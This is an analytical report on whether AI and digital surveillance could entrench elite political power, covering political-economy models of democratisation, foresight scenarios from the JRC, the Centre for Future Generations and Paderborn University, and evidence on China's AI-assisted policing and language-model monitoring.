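# AI, digital surveillance and the entrenchment of elite political power: scenarios, mechanisms and plausibility

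## What the scenario claims, and what normally limits rulers

Researchers in AI governance, economics and political science have begun to study how artificial intelligence could entrench elite power. In this scenario, a small group uses AI to monitor a population, control what people learn, and do the work of the officials, soldiers and employees it once depended on, until no one can realistically remove the group from power. An *elite* is the small group that decides the important political questions, whether its members hold office, command forces or own key companies. *Entrenchment* is a change that makes such a group much harder to remove by election, revolt, coup or outside pressure.

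A scenario is a structured story of a possible future that people use to test decisions, usually without giving it a probability. A forecast states how likely something is, such as a 5 percent chance that a particular government will use AI to end competitive elections by 2040. A scenario would describe how the government might do this, and could be useful even if the chance is small. Calling a scenario plausible means only that it could happen, given what is known. The economist Daron Acemoglu took roughly this position early on, in *Harms of AI* (2021). He found no conclusive evidence that the costs he described were imminent or substantial, but argued for studying them before they became hard to reverse.

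### The causal chain

The scenario starts with the cost of surveillance. In its final years, East Germany's political police, the Stasi, employed around 90,000 people and relied on roughly 190,000 informants, in a country of about 16 million. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, calculates that this was one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants, and suggests that AI could monitor every citizen continuously at a fraction of the cost.

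The scenario also requires cheap monitoring to weaken opposition. People who want to resist a government must find one another and learn that others share their grievance, and both steps leave traces in messages, payments and movements. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021), surveillance makes censorship, repression and co-optation (buying off potential opponents) more precise and cost-effective. A government that can identify twenty organisers can arrest them instead of punishing a whole town, and if it also controls the news, the town may never hear of the arrests.

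The next step in the scenario is automation. A ruler who has silenced the opposition still needs clerks to process orders, soldiers to carry them out and workers to produce the income that pays for both. If AI systems take over enough of this work, those people lose the power that came from being needed. In the last step, the ruling group becomes very hard to remove because it faces little organised opposition and depends on few people.

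Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The first can also work in reverse, since citizens can monitor rulers. In 2016 Brazilian activists launched Operação Serenata de Amor, whose software, as Page recounts, flags suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review of the field, finds grounds for both fears and hopes, with the outcome depending on the design of the technology and of the institutions around it. The chain therefore depends on the unstated premise that rulers gain more from the tools than everyone else does.

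### Concentration, entrenchment and three kinds of elite

Power concentrates when fewer people make more of the decisions, but it can be concentrated without being entrenched. Winston Churchill's wartime government held emergency powers far beyond those of a peacetime cabinet, but British voters voted him out in July 1945.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, builds this distinction into its definition. Power here means an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours even when others resist. The paper applies the term *extreme AI-driven power concentration* only when three conditions are all met: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority, and the resulting order sustains itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with an enormous share of the AI market might meet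 only the first condition. The threshold is deliberately high, and entrenchment can happen well below it, in one country and for one generation. *Lock-in* is the most extreme form of entrenchment, in which a political order could persist for a very long time.

Different elites face different threats to their power. A ruling party or dictator has no competitive election to lose, but it fears a popular revolution or a palace coup. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* takes these two challenges from the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on authoritarian regimes.

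An elected leader who wants to dismantle the limits on the office must first get past courts, rival parties, journalists and civil servants who answer to the law. AI could help by streamlining the bureaucracy and centralising control over it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* cites commentators who warn of "turn-key authoritarianism", in which one government builds systems for ordinary administration and a later one uses them to rule by authoritarian means. The review also notes that when a policy fails and nobody can tell whether an official or a machine made the decision, voters do not know whom to punish.

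The owners and heads of AI companies command no police or army, but they have leverage because they supply things that others cannot do without. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These figures show dependence on a few suppliers, not political rule, and a state can still tax, regulate or seize a company on its territory. To entrench itself politically, a company would have to capture a government, or make one so dependent that its formal power to regulate meant little.

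### What has limited rulers so far

Every ruler has needed other people, and most of the limits on rulers come from that need. Crowds can make a country ungovernable. Generals, ministers and security chiefs can defect and take a faction with them. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order, or carry it out so slowly that it has no effect. Workers can strike and taxpayers can evade taxes, though this matters less in a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Elections can remove leaders on a fixed schedule if officials count the votes honestly and the losers leave office. Foreign rivals can defeat a government or outperform it until its own supporters lose patience. Death also limits how long any leader can rule.

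East Germany shows how these limits work together. It was one of the most closely watched societies in history, yet on 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. Moscow had made clear that its troops would not rescue the regime. The Stasi's files were of little use once the security forces held back and Moscow withdrew its protection, so a ruler who had automated only the informants' work would still have been vulnerable.

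Stead and Hobbs suggest how AI could weaken most of these limits. Loyal AI systems could replace the coalition of senior figures who might otherwise lead a challenge. Automated labour, armed forces and law enforcement could make ordinary people's cooperation unnecessary. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could put a country or company beyond its rivals' reach, and values built into AI systems could outlast the leader who chose them. Stead and Hobbs do not estimate how strong any of these mechanisms is.

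### Why elites concede power

Many rulers have given away some of their power, which is odd if rulers prefer to keep it. In an influential explanation, *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites in nineteenth-century Europe had little choice but to extend voting rights, because the alternative was revolution. Extending those rights cost the rich money. In Britain, tax rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

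In their argument, a frightened elite would rather offer the crowd money than votes, but nothing holds it to that promise once the crowd goes home. *The prize in economic sciences 2024* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024) describes the same dilemma, in which people doubt that their rulers will keep to reform once the situation settles down. The vote solves this because it gives people a permanent power to decide, which outlasts their temporary power to disrupt.

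The British record fits reasonably well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the first Reform Act after years of riots, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." When Lord John Russell proposed extending the vote further in the quieter 1850s, the Commons saw no need for it. A sharp economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866 changed that, and the Act of 1867 enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

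*Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) amended the original paper. *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures by Acemoglu (2026), contains a more recent version of the model that includes repression. The elite receives a share θ of national income. In most periods citizens cannot organise, and the elite does as it likes. In each period there is a probability q that they can organise, in which case a revolution would succeed. It would permanently destroy a fraction μ of the economy and leave the rest to the citizens. Citizens receive 1 − θ of national income without a revolution and would receive 1 − μ of that original income after one, so they gain from a revolution only if θ is greater than μ.

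An elite facing that threat can redistribute income while staying in charge, extend the vote, or repress, which costs a fraction κ of income for as long as it lasts. Redistribution is cheaper for the elite than democracy, but citizens accept it only if they expect it to recur. Paradoxically, frequent unrest makes extending the vote less likely, because citizens can expect constant pressure to force the elite to keep redistributing. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the most developed socialist party of its time, built a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. Where redistribution is not credible, the elite democratises only if κ exceeds a threshold. That threshold rises with inequality, since a poorer majority would vote for heavier taxes.

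The lectures concern voting rights, not surveillance, but extending their model is straightforward. Cheap monitoring would push the elite towards repression in two ways. It lowers κ, and it may also lower q by making it harder for people to organise. A lower q raises the value of κ below which repression is the better choice, because the elite pays for repression only in dangerous periods but pays for democracy in all of them. In a separate model, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites may skip the middle options altogether because a small concession looks like weakness and invites larger demands.

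In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues examined the Reform Act of 1832 and transitions in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, and found that credible threats systematically triggered pre-emptive reform. Acemoglu is more cautious in the lectures, where he says that some evidence is consistent with the theory and much remains to be done. The theory is hard to test partly because unrest and reform can each cause the other. Concessions may also be reversed. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) show that redistribution under democracy gives the rich a motive for a coup, so very unequal societies may swing back and forth between democracy and autocracy.

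Rival explanations lead to different expectations about AI. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) argues that elections emerge, even without any threat from citizens, because they are a good way for members of an elite to share power. If that is right, elections could survive a collapse in citizens' leverage as long as the elite remains divided. Another theory, which Acemoglu attributes to Oded Galor and Omer Moav, is that elites extended the vote as part of a profitable investment in an educated workforce. Automation would remove that motive even without digital surveillance.

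### Three costs, compared

A calculation shows how the links of the chain fit together. It is this report's own simplification, uses invented numbers and is much cruder than Acemoglu and Robinson's model. An elite faces demands from the public and picks the response with the smallest expected loss. It loses 12 if it concedes, 20 if it represses and an expected pL + D if it ignores the demands, where p is the chance of being overthrown, L is the loss if that happens and D is the output lost to strikes.

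| Situation | Concede | Repress | Ignore (pL + D) | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12 | 20 | 0.2 × 60 + 10 = 22 | Concede |
| Monitoring cuts the cost of repression | 12 | 8 | 22 | Repress |
| Automation then ends strike losses and p halves | 12 | 8 | 0.1 × 60 + 0 = 6 | Ignore |

In the last row the elite no longer represses, because the public's demands no longer threaten it much. That result depends heavily on p. If automation ended the strike losses but left p at 0.2, ignoring the public would cost 12 and the elite would keep repressing. With D at zero, ignoring costs the elite least only while p is below about 0.13, and p might well rise if automation left millions of people unemployed and angry. L could also rise, because an elite that controls a highly automated economy has more to lose. If L grew to 150, ignoring would cost 15 even at the last row's lower p. AI might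 also make the elite so rich that generous payments would cost it almost nothing, but the public gains no power from payments that the elite can stop at will.

The sketch assumes that the elite knows these numbers, which frightened subjects have good reason to hide. It leaves out foreign rivals, elections that take place whether or not the elite wants them, and people who act on conviction. It also treats the elite as a single decision-maker, which can change the outcome. *Polarization by Design* (2025) presents a model in which a lone elite with cheap tools of persuasion drives society towards polarisation, but competition from a second elite can reverse the effect.

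The largest omission is removal by insiders, who have ousted more authoritarian leaders than mass protests have. The p in the table is only the risk of removal by mass protest, so it could fall to zero without any change in the risk from insiders. Monitoring might help a ruler watch his generals, but somebody has to run the monitoring system, and a system that reduces the number of people needed to control a country also reduces the number needed to seize it.

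## How foresight studies build and describe the scenario

Many of the most detailed descriptions of elite rule under AI come from foresight studies, in which a government agency, university or think tank writes several contrasting scenarios. If the designers decide at the outset that half of the scenarios will be authoritarian, the study can describe life under an elite but cannot explain how the elite took over. A study does contain a causal argument that readers can check if it starts with conditions such as government finances and the cost of training AI systems, and elite rule develops from them later in the story.

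### Two uncertainties as axes

A popular method builds scenarios from two uncertainties. The designers list the forces that could shape the future, choose two that are both important and hard to predict, and draw them as crossing lines. This creates four quadrants, each combining one end of each line, and they write a story for each quadrant.

Misuraca (2019) presents an early European exercise, from about ten years before, that imagined digital government in 2030. Its scenarios varied along two axes, the openness and transparency of government and the "integration of policy intelligence", roughly a government's ability to combine data and analysis when it makes decisions. An open government that uses data well gives "Open Governance", and an open one that uses it badly gives "Self-Service Governance". A closed government that uses data badly gives "Privatised Governance". A closed government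 that uses data well gives "Leviathan Governance", which is close to a surveillance state because the government knows a great deal about its citizens and shows them little of what it does.

The method produces stories that are easy to remember and compare, and it makes designers write about futures they dislike. Its weakness is that everything else has to follow from two choices. The loyalty of the army, the level of unemployment and the strength of foreign rivals could all decide whether a Leviathan survives, but neither axis includes them. The axes also need to be independent. If governments that pool more data nearly always become more secretive, the "Open Governance" corner describes an unlikely world.

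### Many factors in a grid

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The designers list the relevant factors, give each a small number of possible states, write out every combination, discard those that make no sense and group the rest into stories. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method for *The future of AI* (2025).

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. They removed those that were mainly causes or consequences of others and turned the remaining nine into yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold and whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The nine questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers.

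The researchers then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. They describe four exclusions:

- An AI arms race between the United States and China does not happen unless AI can automate AI research, because governments would otherwise see less reason to race.
- Without automated research, the difficulty of keeping very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals is less critical, so the researchers left out worlds in which that problem remains unsolved.
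- One developer cannot have a clear lead while America's lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international agreement.
- Powerful models that anyone can download do not appear without large-scale misuse.

These exclusions alone would cut the 512 combinations to 210. The first two leave 5 of the 8 combinations of the factors they involve, the third leaves 7 of 8, and the fourth leaves 3 of 4. The ninth factor can still take either value, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The researchers reached about ten stories by grouping similar worlds and judging which ones policymakers most needed to see.

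The third and fourth exclusions matter for elite power. CFG defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, which, read literally, includes no lead at all. The third exclusion therefore removes worlds in which a Chinese developer is clearly ahead and no agreement exists, and an authoritarian ruling party might have first access to the best AI. The fourth removes a future that would favour people outside the elite, since CFG regards downloadable models as a way to prevent power from concentrating. The researchers accept that such models could exist without large-scale misuse, but left that combination out because misuse was more relevant to policy. So a future's absence from the final set does not mean that experts found it implausible.

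None of the nine questions is about who governs a country or how closely the government watches its people. The most relevant one is about safeguards, and it counts AI persuasion that shifts an election result by more than 3 percent as large-scale misuse. The researchers add political power later, when they write the stories.

### Experts in rounds

Because these studies depend so much on judgement, many ask outside experts to check it. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts first answer questions separately and usually anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts reconsider their own, sometimes over several rounds.

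CFG used parts of this method. It consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and deliberately excluded people with direct ties to industry. The experts commented on drafts in writing and debated them in online meetings, which lack the anonymity of a classic Delphi survey. CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict, but some experts thought the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so the final version includes both endings.

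Researchers at Paderborn University in Germany have also questioned experts in rounds. For *Digital Futures Between Participatory Digital Democracy and Participatory Digital Fascism*, Fuchs, Friesch and Museba (2026) surveyed specialists in digital democracy on how they judged the present and possible futures of digital society. When inviting experts to the second round, Fuchs promised to publish the data from both rounds, which should let others see how much opinions changed.

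The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), used workshops instead. For *Futures of EU democracy*, Dujardin, Goran and colleagues (2026) started with more than a thousand early signs of change gathered over sixteen months. They kept 62 and sorted them into nine emerging issues, such as the growing popularity of unelected experts in government. More than 80 experts then drew "futures wheels", writing an issue in the middle of a page, its likely consequences around it, and then the consequences of those consequences. They voted on the best and worst outcomes and traced what might lead to each. The JRC team combined recurring ideas into four scenarios and asked around 50 experts to add detail about how each future would be governed. An in-house AI tool helped with some of the drafting.

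Agreement among experts is some evidence that a scenario is plausible, because it shows that the story makes sense to informed people. The evidence is weaker when the same people contribute to several studies. CFG's group included two members of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, and CFG used that scenario's figures as an upper limit for its own estimates of computing power. The JRC had published a scenario of rule by technology companies several years before the 2026 report.

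### Two older templates

The idea of a small, secure group ruling over an excluded majority is older than current AI. In *Great Transition* (2002), the Global Scenario Group, an international team that studied sustainable development, described a future called "Fortress World". In this scenario, environmental damage, poverty and conflict push the world towards collapse, and powerful groups respond with authoritarian rule. They retreat into protected enclaves and take control of the resources they need, while most people live in poverty outside. The team thought the excluded might eventually rise up, especially if the elites fell out with one another.

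Climate researchers have a less violent version of the scenario in SSP4, the fourth of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The pathways are stories about the twenty-first century that Brian O'Neill and colleagues set out in 2017, and other researchers combine them with models of population, growth and emissions. Four of the pathways sit at the corners of a grid, with the difficulty of cutting emissions on one axis and the difficulty of adapting to a warmer climate on the other. SSP4 had to describe a world where cutting emissions is easy and adapting is hard.

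O'Neill and colleagues described that corner as a highly unequal world. A well-educated, internationally connected minority develops clean technology, while much of the population is too poor to protect itself from floods and droughts. Unequal investment in education leads to unequal economic opportunities and then to unequal political power. A small political and business elite comes to hold most of that power, even in democracies, and vulnerable groups have little representation.

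SSP4 shows that an elite could entrench itself without secret police if the majority lacks the education, money and organisation to challenge it. Neither SSP4 nor Fortress World gives the elite cheap automated monitoring or machines that can replace its workers. Fortress World relies on human guards, who might change sides, and the prosperous firms in SSP4 still need skilled staff. AI could therefore strengthen the elite in both scenarios, but it could also reduce the inequality that drives SSP4 if it made good teaching and medical advice cheap for everyone.

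### Governments that watch their citizens

The US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American government, describes a future in which surveillance backfires. In "Renaissance of Democracies", one of the *Scenarios for 2040* in its 2021 report *Global Trends 2040*, China and Russia spend years tightening social controls and monitoring. Leading scientists and entrepreneurs respond by seeking asylum in the United States and Europe, and innovation at home suffers. By the mid-2030s, the democracies lead in AI, robotics and several other technologies, and their success persuades Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria to embrace transparent democracy.

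More monitoring may not always make a government more secure, because a government that frightens its most capable citizens may lose them. The scenario does not show how large this effect is. In it, China also suffers from an ageing population, high debt and an inefficient state-directed economy, while Russia depends too heavily on energy exports and its elite fights over power after Putin. Both countries might still decline without the surveillance.

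A regime can also be weak abroad without losing power at home. The Council expects economic stagnation and repression to undermine both regimes and make them more aggressive towards their neighbours, but it does not describe anyone removing them. The loss of talent would also matter less if AI systems could do much of the research that emigrant scientists had done, although a country that had lost its scientists might struggle to build or buy such systems.

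In *The Futures of Digital Democracy*, Paderborn researchers Fuchs, Museba and Friesch (2026) wrote four stories about society in 2050, which they call realist science fiction. The stories vary along two axes. One runs from democracy to authoritarianism, and the other from representation, in which officials act on people's behalf, to participation, in which people take part directly. Two of the four stories are therefore authoritarian, and Paderborn University's *Digital Democracy and Society 2050* summarises both. In "representative digital authoritarianism", technology is used mainly for surveillance, control and the consolidation of power. In "participatory digital authoritarianism", people formally take part in politics, but their participation strengthens the rulers.

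The participatory version is subtler and may be harder to resist. A government that invites comments on its plans hears about discontent early, which eases the dictator's information problem, the difficulty of learning what frightened people really think. It can correct small grievances before they become protests, and people who took part may find it harder to call the result illegitimate. The benefit to the government depends on honest answers, which people have less reason to give if they think it will punish critics.

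In the JRC's "Technocratic Governance Overreach", elected politicians hand executive posts to experts, who at first govern well. Political parties come to rely on these experts whenever they form a government, and by the 2040s many citizens feel that voting makes little difference. Parliament knows less than the executive and defers to it, while like-minded experts fill the courts. The government increases surveillance and eventually becomes powerful enough to abolish some democratic procedures. Citizens still take part in consultations, but officials use their answers mainly to build simulated populations for testing policies.

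Dujardin and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this system through an invented character, Maria Lopez, a retired Spanish union organiser with arthritis. She campaigns against the experts, but her loyalties are divided because the government gives her better healthcare, housing and welfare than she thinks a truly democratic one would. They also consider the system fragile, because a government that people accept only for its results risks losing their support when a crisis it cannot control ruins those results.

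### Companies that governments cannot do without

In some scenarios, the elite consists of the people who run technology companies. The Joint Research Centre explored this possibility with experts and members of the public in its project *The Future of Government 2030+*. According to the centre's *A Citizen Centric Perspective on New Government Models*, more than 150 citizens took part. Their workshops produced 20 stories, which the project turned into four scenarios, according to the P2P Foundation's summary of the project. In one of these, "Private Algocracy", giant digital companies hold power over citizens and governments. In another, "Over-Regulatocracy", the state uses technology to overprotect people with too many rules.

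The Private Algocracy scenario starts after power over data, and therefore over decisions, has "fully moved to multinational data companies", according to a description that the University of Zagreb circulated. That starting point suits a discussion of life under such companies, but it leaves out why governments let the shift happen.

The JRC's 2026 report supplies an answer in a scenario called "Big Tech Power Grab", which it sets out as a dated sequence:

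1. In the late 2020s, a few companies control social media, online advertising and online shopping, and the EU fails to enforce its rules on data and content.
2. By the mid-2030s, personalised feeds have replaced the traditional media. People no longer share a common set of facts, and trust in political authorities falls.
3. Populist governments that are short of money turn to the companies for data on what voters want. The companies' platforms gradually become the main way to deal with the state.
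4. In the early 2040s, the companies buy large amounts of government debt and use this leverage to promote their own AI systems for running public services.
5. By the late 2040s, the companies have taken over healthcare, education and energy, and they monitor every aspect of people's lives.

People in this future can still vote, using tokens they receive according to a social score that rewards obedience and consumption. They choose among proposals the companies have already selected. A "Citizen Feedback System" collects complaints and hands out small rewards, and the companies use what they learn to tighten control. This arrangement resembles Paderborn's participatory authoritarianism, with company executives in place of a ruling party.

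Some steps are much easier to believe than others. The first has a factual basis, since governments already depend on a few firms for cloud computing, and Stead and Hobbs documented concentration in chips and data centres. The fourth step is the weakest. Lenders can impose conditions on an indebted government, but the government can also tax them, restrict their business or refuse to pay. The story does not explain who commands the member states' police and armies, or why they would side with the companies. It also requires rival firms to cooperate for decades, although tension between them is growing by the end.

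CFG's scenario "Big AI" takes less time and requires fewer dramatic changes. It assumes that AI agents become very useful but still need human oversight, and that a handful of American companies dominate because each new model costs billions. In one of its two endings, "Silicon blackmail", the US president issues an order in 2027 that bars cloud providers from hosting the training of large downloadable models. Washington claims the order applies abroad and backs it by threatening tighter controls on chip exports. The European Commission responds by enforcing its own technology laws more strictly, and two of the five leading firms suspend their European operations.

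The other three stay, and European offices come to depend on their tools. The five firms are rumoured to have divided up the world market, Chinese systems remain under suspicion, and most downloadable alternatives have disappeared. The remaining firms then hint that they might leave too, which could cripple the European economy. The Commission refuses to give in, the firms begin pausing their services, and by late 2028 Europe is struggling to keep essential digital systems running.

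The companies in this story hold power because their customers cannot switch. They have no police and do not need the most advanced AI possible. CFG expects them to spend less on very large training runs than in the other ending, because they concentrate on selling products. In an analysis of the scenarios' main themes, CFG notes that large technology companies have already repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a negotiating tactic.

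The other ending, "The agent economy", shows what would weaken that power. The United States again restricts large downloadable models, but Europe requires AI developers who receive public money to release their models openly. A European company trains a competitive system on a new European computing cluster. One American firm carries out its threat to leave, and the other four stay. Because the two endings share a starting point, comparing them illustrates the argument that a threat to leave works only if customers have no alternative supplier.

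"Silicon blackmail" still describes something well short of entrenched rule. The firms cause great harm, but by the end they have won no concession from the Commission and have given up much of a large market. They also owe part of their position to an American president's order, which a later president could withdraw. The story is a good account of how a foreign company could pressure a government, but a much weaker account of how a company could become impossible to remove from power in its own country.

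### The studies compared

Where a study names no way back, the table gives the one that its account of the rulers' power suggests.

| Scenario | Date and horizon | Method | Who rules | Means of control | What could reverse it | Likelihood given? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortress World (Global Scenario Group) | 2002; twenty-first century | Narrative of global crisis | Elites in protected enclaves | Force; control of resources | Uprising by the excluded; splits among elites | No |
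| SSP4 (O'Neill and colleagues) | 2017; to 2100 | Two climate axes, with modelling | Small political and business elite | Unequal education, wealth and representation | Wider access to education and political power | No |
| Renaissance of Democracies (National Intelligence Council) | 2021; to 2040 | Narrative with a history of how the world got there | Existing governments in China and Russia | Monitoring and repression | Loss of talent, stagnation, stronger democratic rivals | No |
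| Private Algocracy (Joint Research Centre) | 2019; 2030 and beyond | Citizen workshops | Multinational data companies | Control of data and analysis | Governments regain the power to regulate | No |
| Two kinds of digital authoritarianism (Paderborn University) | 2026; to 2050 | Two political axes; storytelling | Authoritarian government | Surveillance, or participation that serves the rulers | Stronger democratic values and institutions | No |
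| Technocratic Governance Overreach (Dujardin and colleagues) | 2026; to 2050 | Futures wheels and expert workshops | Unelected experts | Expertise, surveillance, compliant courts | A crisis that ruins the government's results | No |
| Big Tech Power Grab (Dujardin and colleagues) | 2026; to 2050 | Futures wheels and expert workshops | Technology companies | Monitoring, tokens, control of news and services | Rivalry between companies; encrypted resistance networks; states elsewhere | No |
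| Silicon blackmail (Centre for Future Generations) | 2025; to late 2028 | Factor grid and expert feedback | Five American AI firms, through leverage over governments | Threat to withdraw essential services | Competitive European or open alternatives | No |

The last column is the same in every row by design. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that readers would think about each path rather than about which was most probable. Dujardin and colleagues go further and describe their four futures as extremes, not as probable outcomes. The proportion of scenarios that end in elite rule is therefore not a measure of risk.

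### Does the study derive elite rule or assume it?

The Paderborn study most clearly assumes its authoritarian outcomes. One of its axes has authoritarianism at one end, so half of its futures would be authoritarian even if the real chance were one in a thousand. Its contrast between open repression and managed participation is useful for comparing kinds of authoritarian rule, but the study cannot show that digital technology leads to either. Leviathan Governance has much the same limitation, since its designers chose secrecy as one end of an axis.

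The National Intelligence Council starts with existing authoritarian governments and makes a causal argument about what happens to them next. That argument is relevant to whether such rule would last, but it explains little about how it begins.

Fortress World derives elite rule from global crisis, and SSP4 derives it from unequal education. SSP4 deserves some caution because its designers were looking for a society that would be good at cutting emissions and bad at adapting to climate change, and a divided one fitted. Their reasoning from inequality to political power may well be sound, but they chose it because it led to that kind of society.

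A similar problem affects Big Tech Power Grab, even though it has the most detailed chain. The JRC team first collected consequences that experts had suggested, grouped those that seemed to belong together, and then worked out the order in which they might happen. The smooth progression from one decade to the next is therefore no evidence that events would follow it, though the chain could still be right. Each step needs separate support, and the purchase of government debt has very little support.

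The technocratic scenario is more coherent. It begins with powers that executives already have, and people have a reason to accept each further step because the government keeps delivering good services. Its weak point is that political parties would have to keep giving important posts to outsiders even when their own politicians want them.

In "Big AI", CFG assumes that a few firms dominate and argues that this leads to leverage over Europe. The firms' dominance is in its list of starting assumptions, and centralised development is one of the two variables it uses to sort its scenarios. The argument from dominance to leverage is reasonably convincing, because CFG explains why customers cannot switch and tells a second story in which they can. Readers who doubt that the market will stay so concentrated have no reason to accept the conclusion about Europe.

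The JRC also assumes that surveillance works. In Big Tech Power Grab, a fictional employee, Nyasha Dube, decides to pass information to a resistance movement and removes her watch because she knows it can detect unusual thoughts and emotions. But her earbuds and a nearby streetlamp have already filed a report. Dujardin and colleagues do not say who would have to read such reports, or how many the devices would file about people who were merely tired or upset.

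## From mass monitoring to selective punishment

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage et al., 2018) includes a scenario about Avinash, who is fed up with cyberattacks and corruption. He posts long rants urging people to protest, orders materials for a sign and buys smoke bombs for the end of a speech he plans to give in a park. The next day, a police officer comes to his workplace and says a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a potential threat. When Avinash objects, the officer tells him he can't argue with 99.9 percent accuracy.

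Before the visit, a real police force would have to collect the posts and shopping records, link them to one man, and turn them into a score of how risky he is. An officer would then have to decide whether the score justifies action, and the state would have to choose a punishment. If all of this works, the result is *targeted repression*, which means punishing selected individuals instead of whole groups or places. AI makes the early steps much cheaper but helps less with the later ones, where errors from the early steps accumulate.

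The system in the story is right that Avinash is planning a protest. But somebody made a political decision to treat that as a threat when they built the system, and greater accuracy would not change that decision.

### Collecting records and linking them

Most of the public evidence comes from China. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws on procurement documents, police announcements and state media. It cites outside estimates that China has hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras. That much footage would be nearly useless if officers had to watch it. In the 2010s computer vision became good enough to recognise faces reliably and sort huge volumes of images, and police across China began to combine cameras with phone trackers and biometric databases.

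The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district combines many of these sources. It tracks 150 "vital signs", including emergency calls, park visitors and waste disposal violations, and Western media reported in 2021 that it drew on at least 290,000 cameras. Townships run their own platforms under it. In 2023 one of them, Zhangjiang, ordered a system that could spot illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. The procurement document did not specify which crowds should trigger the alarm. A government can therefore buy such a system as a city service and later use it against protesters.

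In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei, a political scientist who studies China's security state, points out that cameras mostly record what people do in public, and that people can wear masks or leave their phones at home. He says facial recognition cameras also need constant cleaning, and local governments, which cover about 85 percent of China's domestic security spending, may struggle to pay for upkeep.

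The police also have to match records to the right person, which China's security services have struggled to do for years. Schwarck (2017), in *Behind the Golden Shield*, described a nationwide network whose surveillance equipment was still being linked to the personal information in public records. A "smart policing" drive that year pushed provincial police bureaus to merge their data, though netaskari, in *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, calls those bureaus notoriously fragmented. Rinaldi and Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, find that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security but still has not unified the bureaucracy beneath him. They see AI platforms as a workaround for that fragmentation that may create new vulnerabilities.

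The workaround can be effective when the police already know who they are looking for. Ryan and colleagues cite a police newspaper's 2020 report that Hangzhou's system matched a man on the street with a known fugitive, and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. During the "White Paper" protests of late 2022, when people held up blank sheets to oppose Covid lockdowns, the authorities traced even some protesters who had covered their faces and had no previous contact with the police. Officers visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. But linked databases also spread mistakes, so if someone assigns a phone to the wrong person, every agency that uses the record gets the same error.

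### What language models add

Older monitoring software can recognise a face, read a number plate or find a banned word, but it cannot follow a conversation. A keyword filter for "protest" misses friends who agree to "go for a walk" on Sunday, and it flags a student writing a history essay. A language model can process the whole exchange, or a transcript of a phone call, and summarise it for an officer in two lines.

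Language models could save an enormous amount of labour. If 10 million people each write 1,000 words of messages and posts a day, they produce 10 billion words. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so reading everything would take about 83,000 analysts, almost as many people as the Stasi employed. When language models do the reading, the main limit is computing power instead of staff.

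Geedge Networks, a company that sells a commercial version of China's internet filter, seems to have run into that constraint. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* describes leaked documents from the company. In early 2024, its researchers were building profiles of people from telecommunications, social media and location data to help predict who might become a political risk. The work appears to be at the research stage. American officials believe the most ambitious version would need more advanced chips than China can acquire, especially if Geedge added intercepted calls or surveillance video.

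Police forces have adopted simpler tools. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that its City Brain had integrated DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, and many local police bureaus made similar announcements that year. The bureau in Weiyuan County, Gansu, said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle characteristics to help deploy officers. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) reports that such models also draw on noise sensors, satellites and reports from social services. These announcements are weak evidence of what the systems can do. Ryan and colleagues judge that generative AI is still at a relatively early stage in China's surveillance networks and warn that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate.

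They also found that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, software that analyses public sentiment in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Most commercial models handle these languages too poorly for this, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the state is paying for the work. With such software, police would need far fewer Uyghur-speaking analysts to read Uyghur messages.

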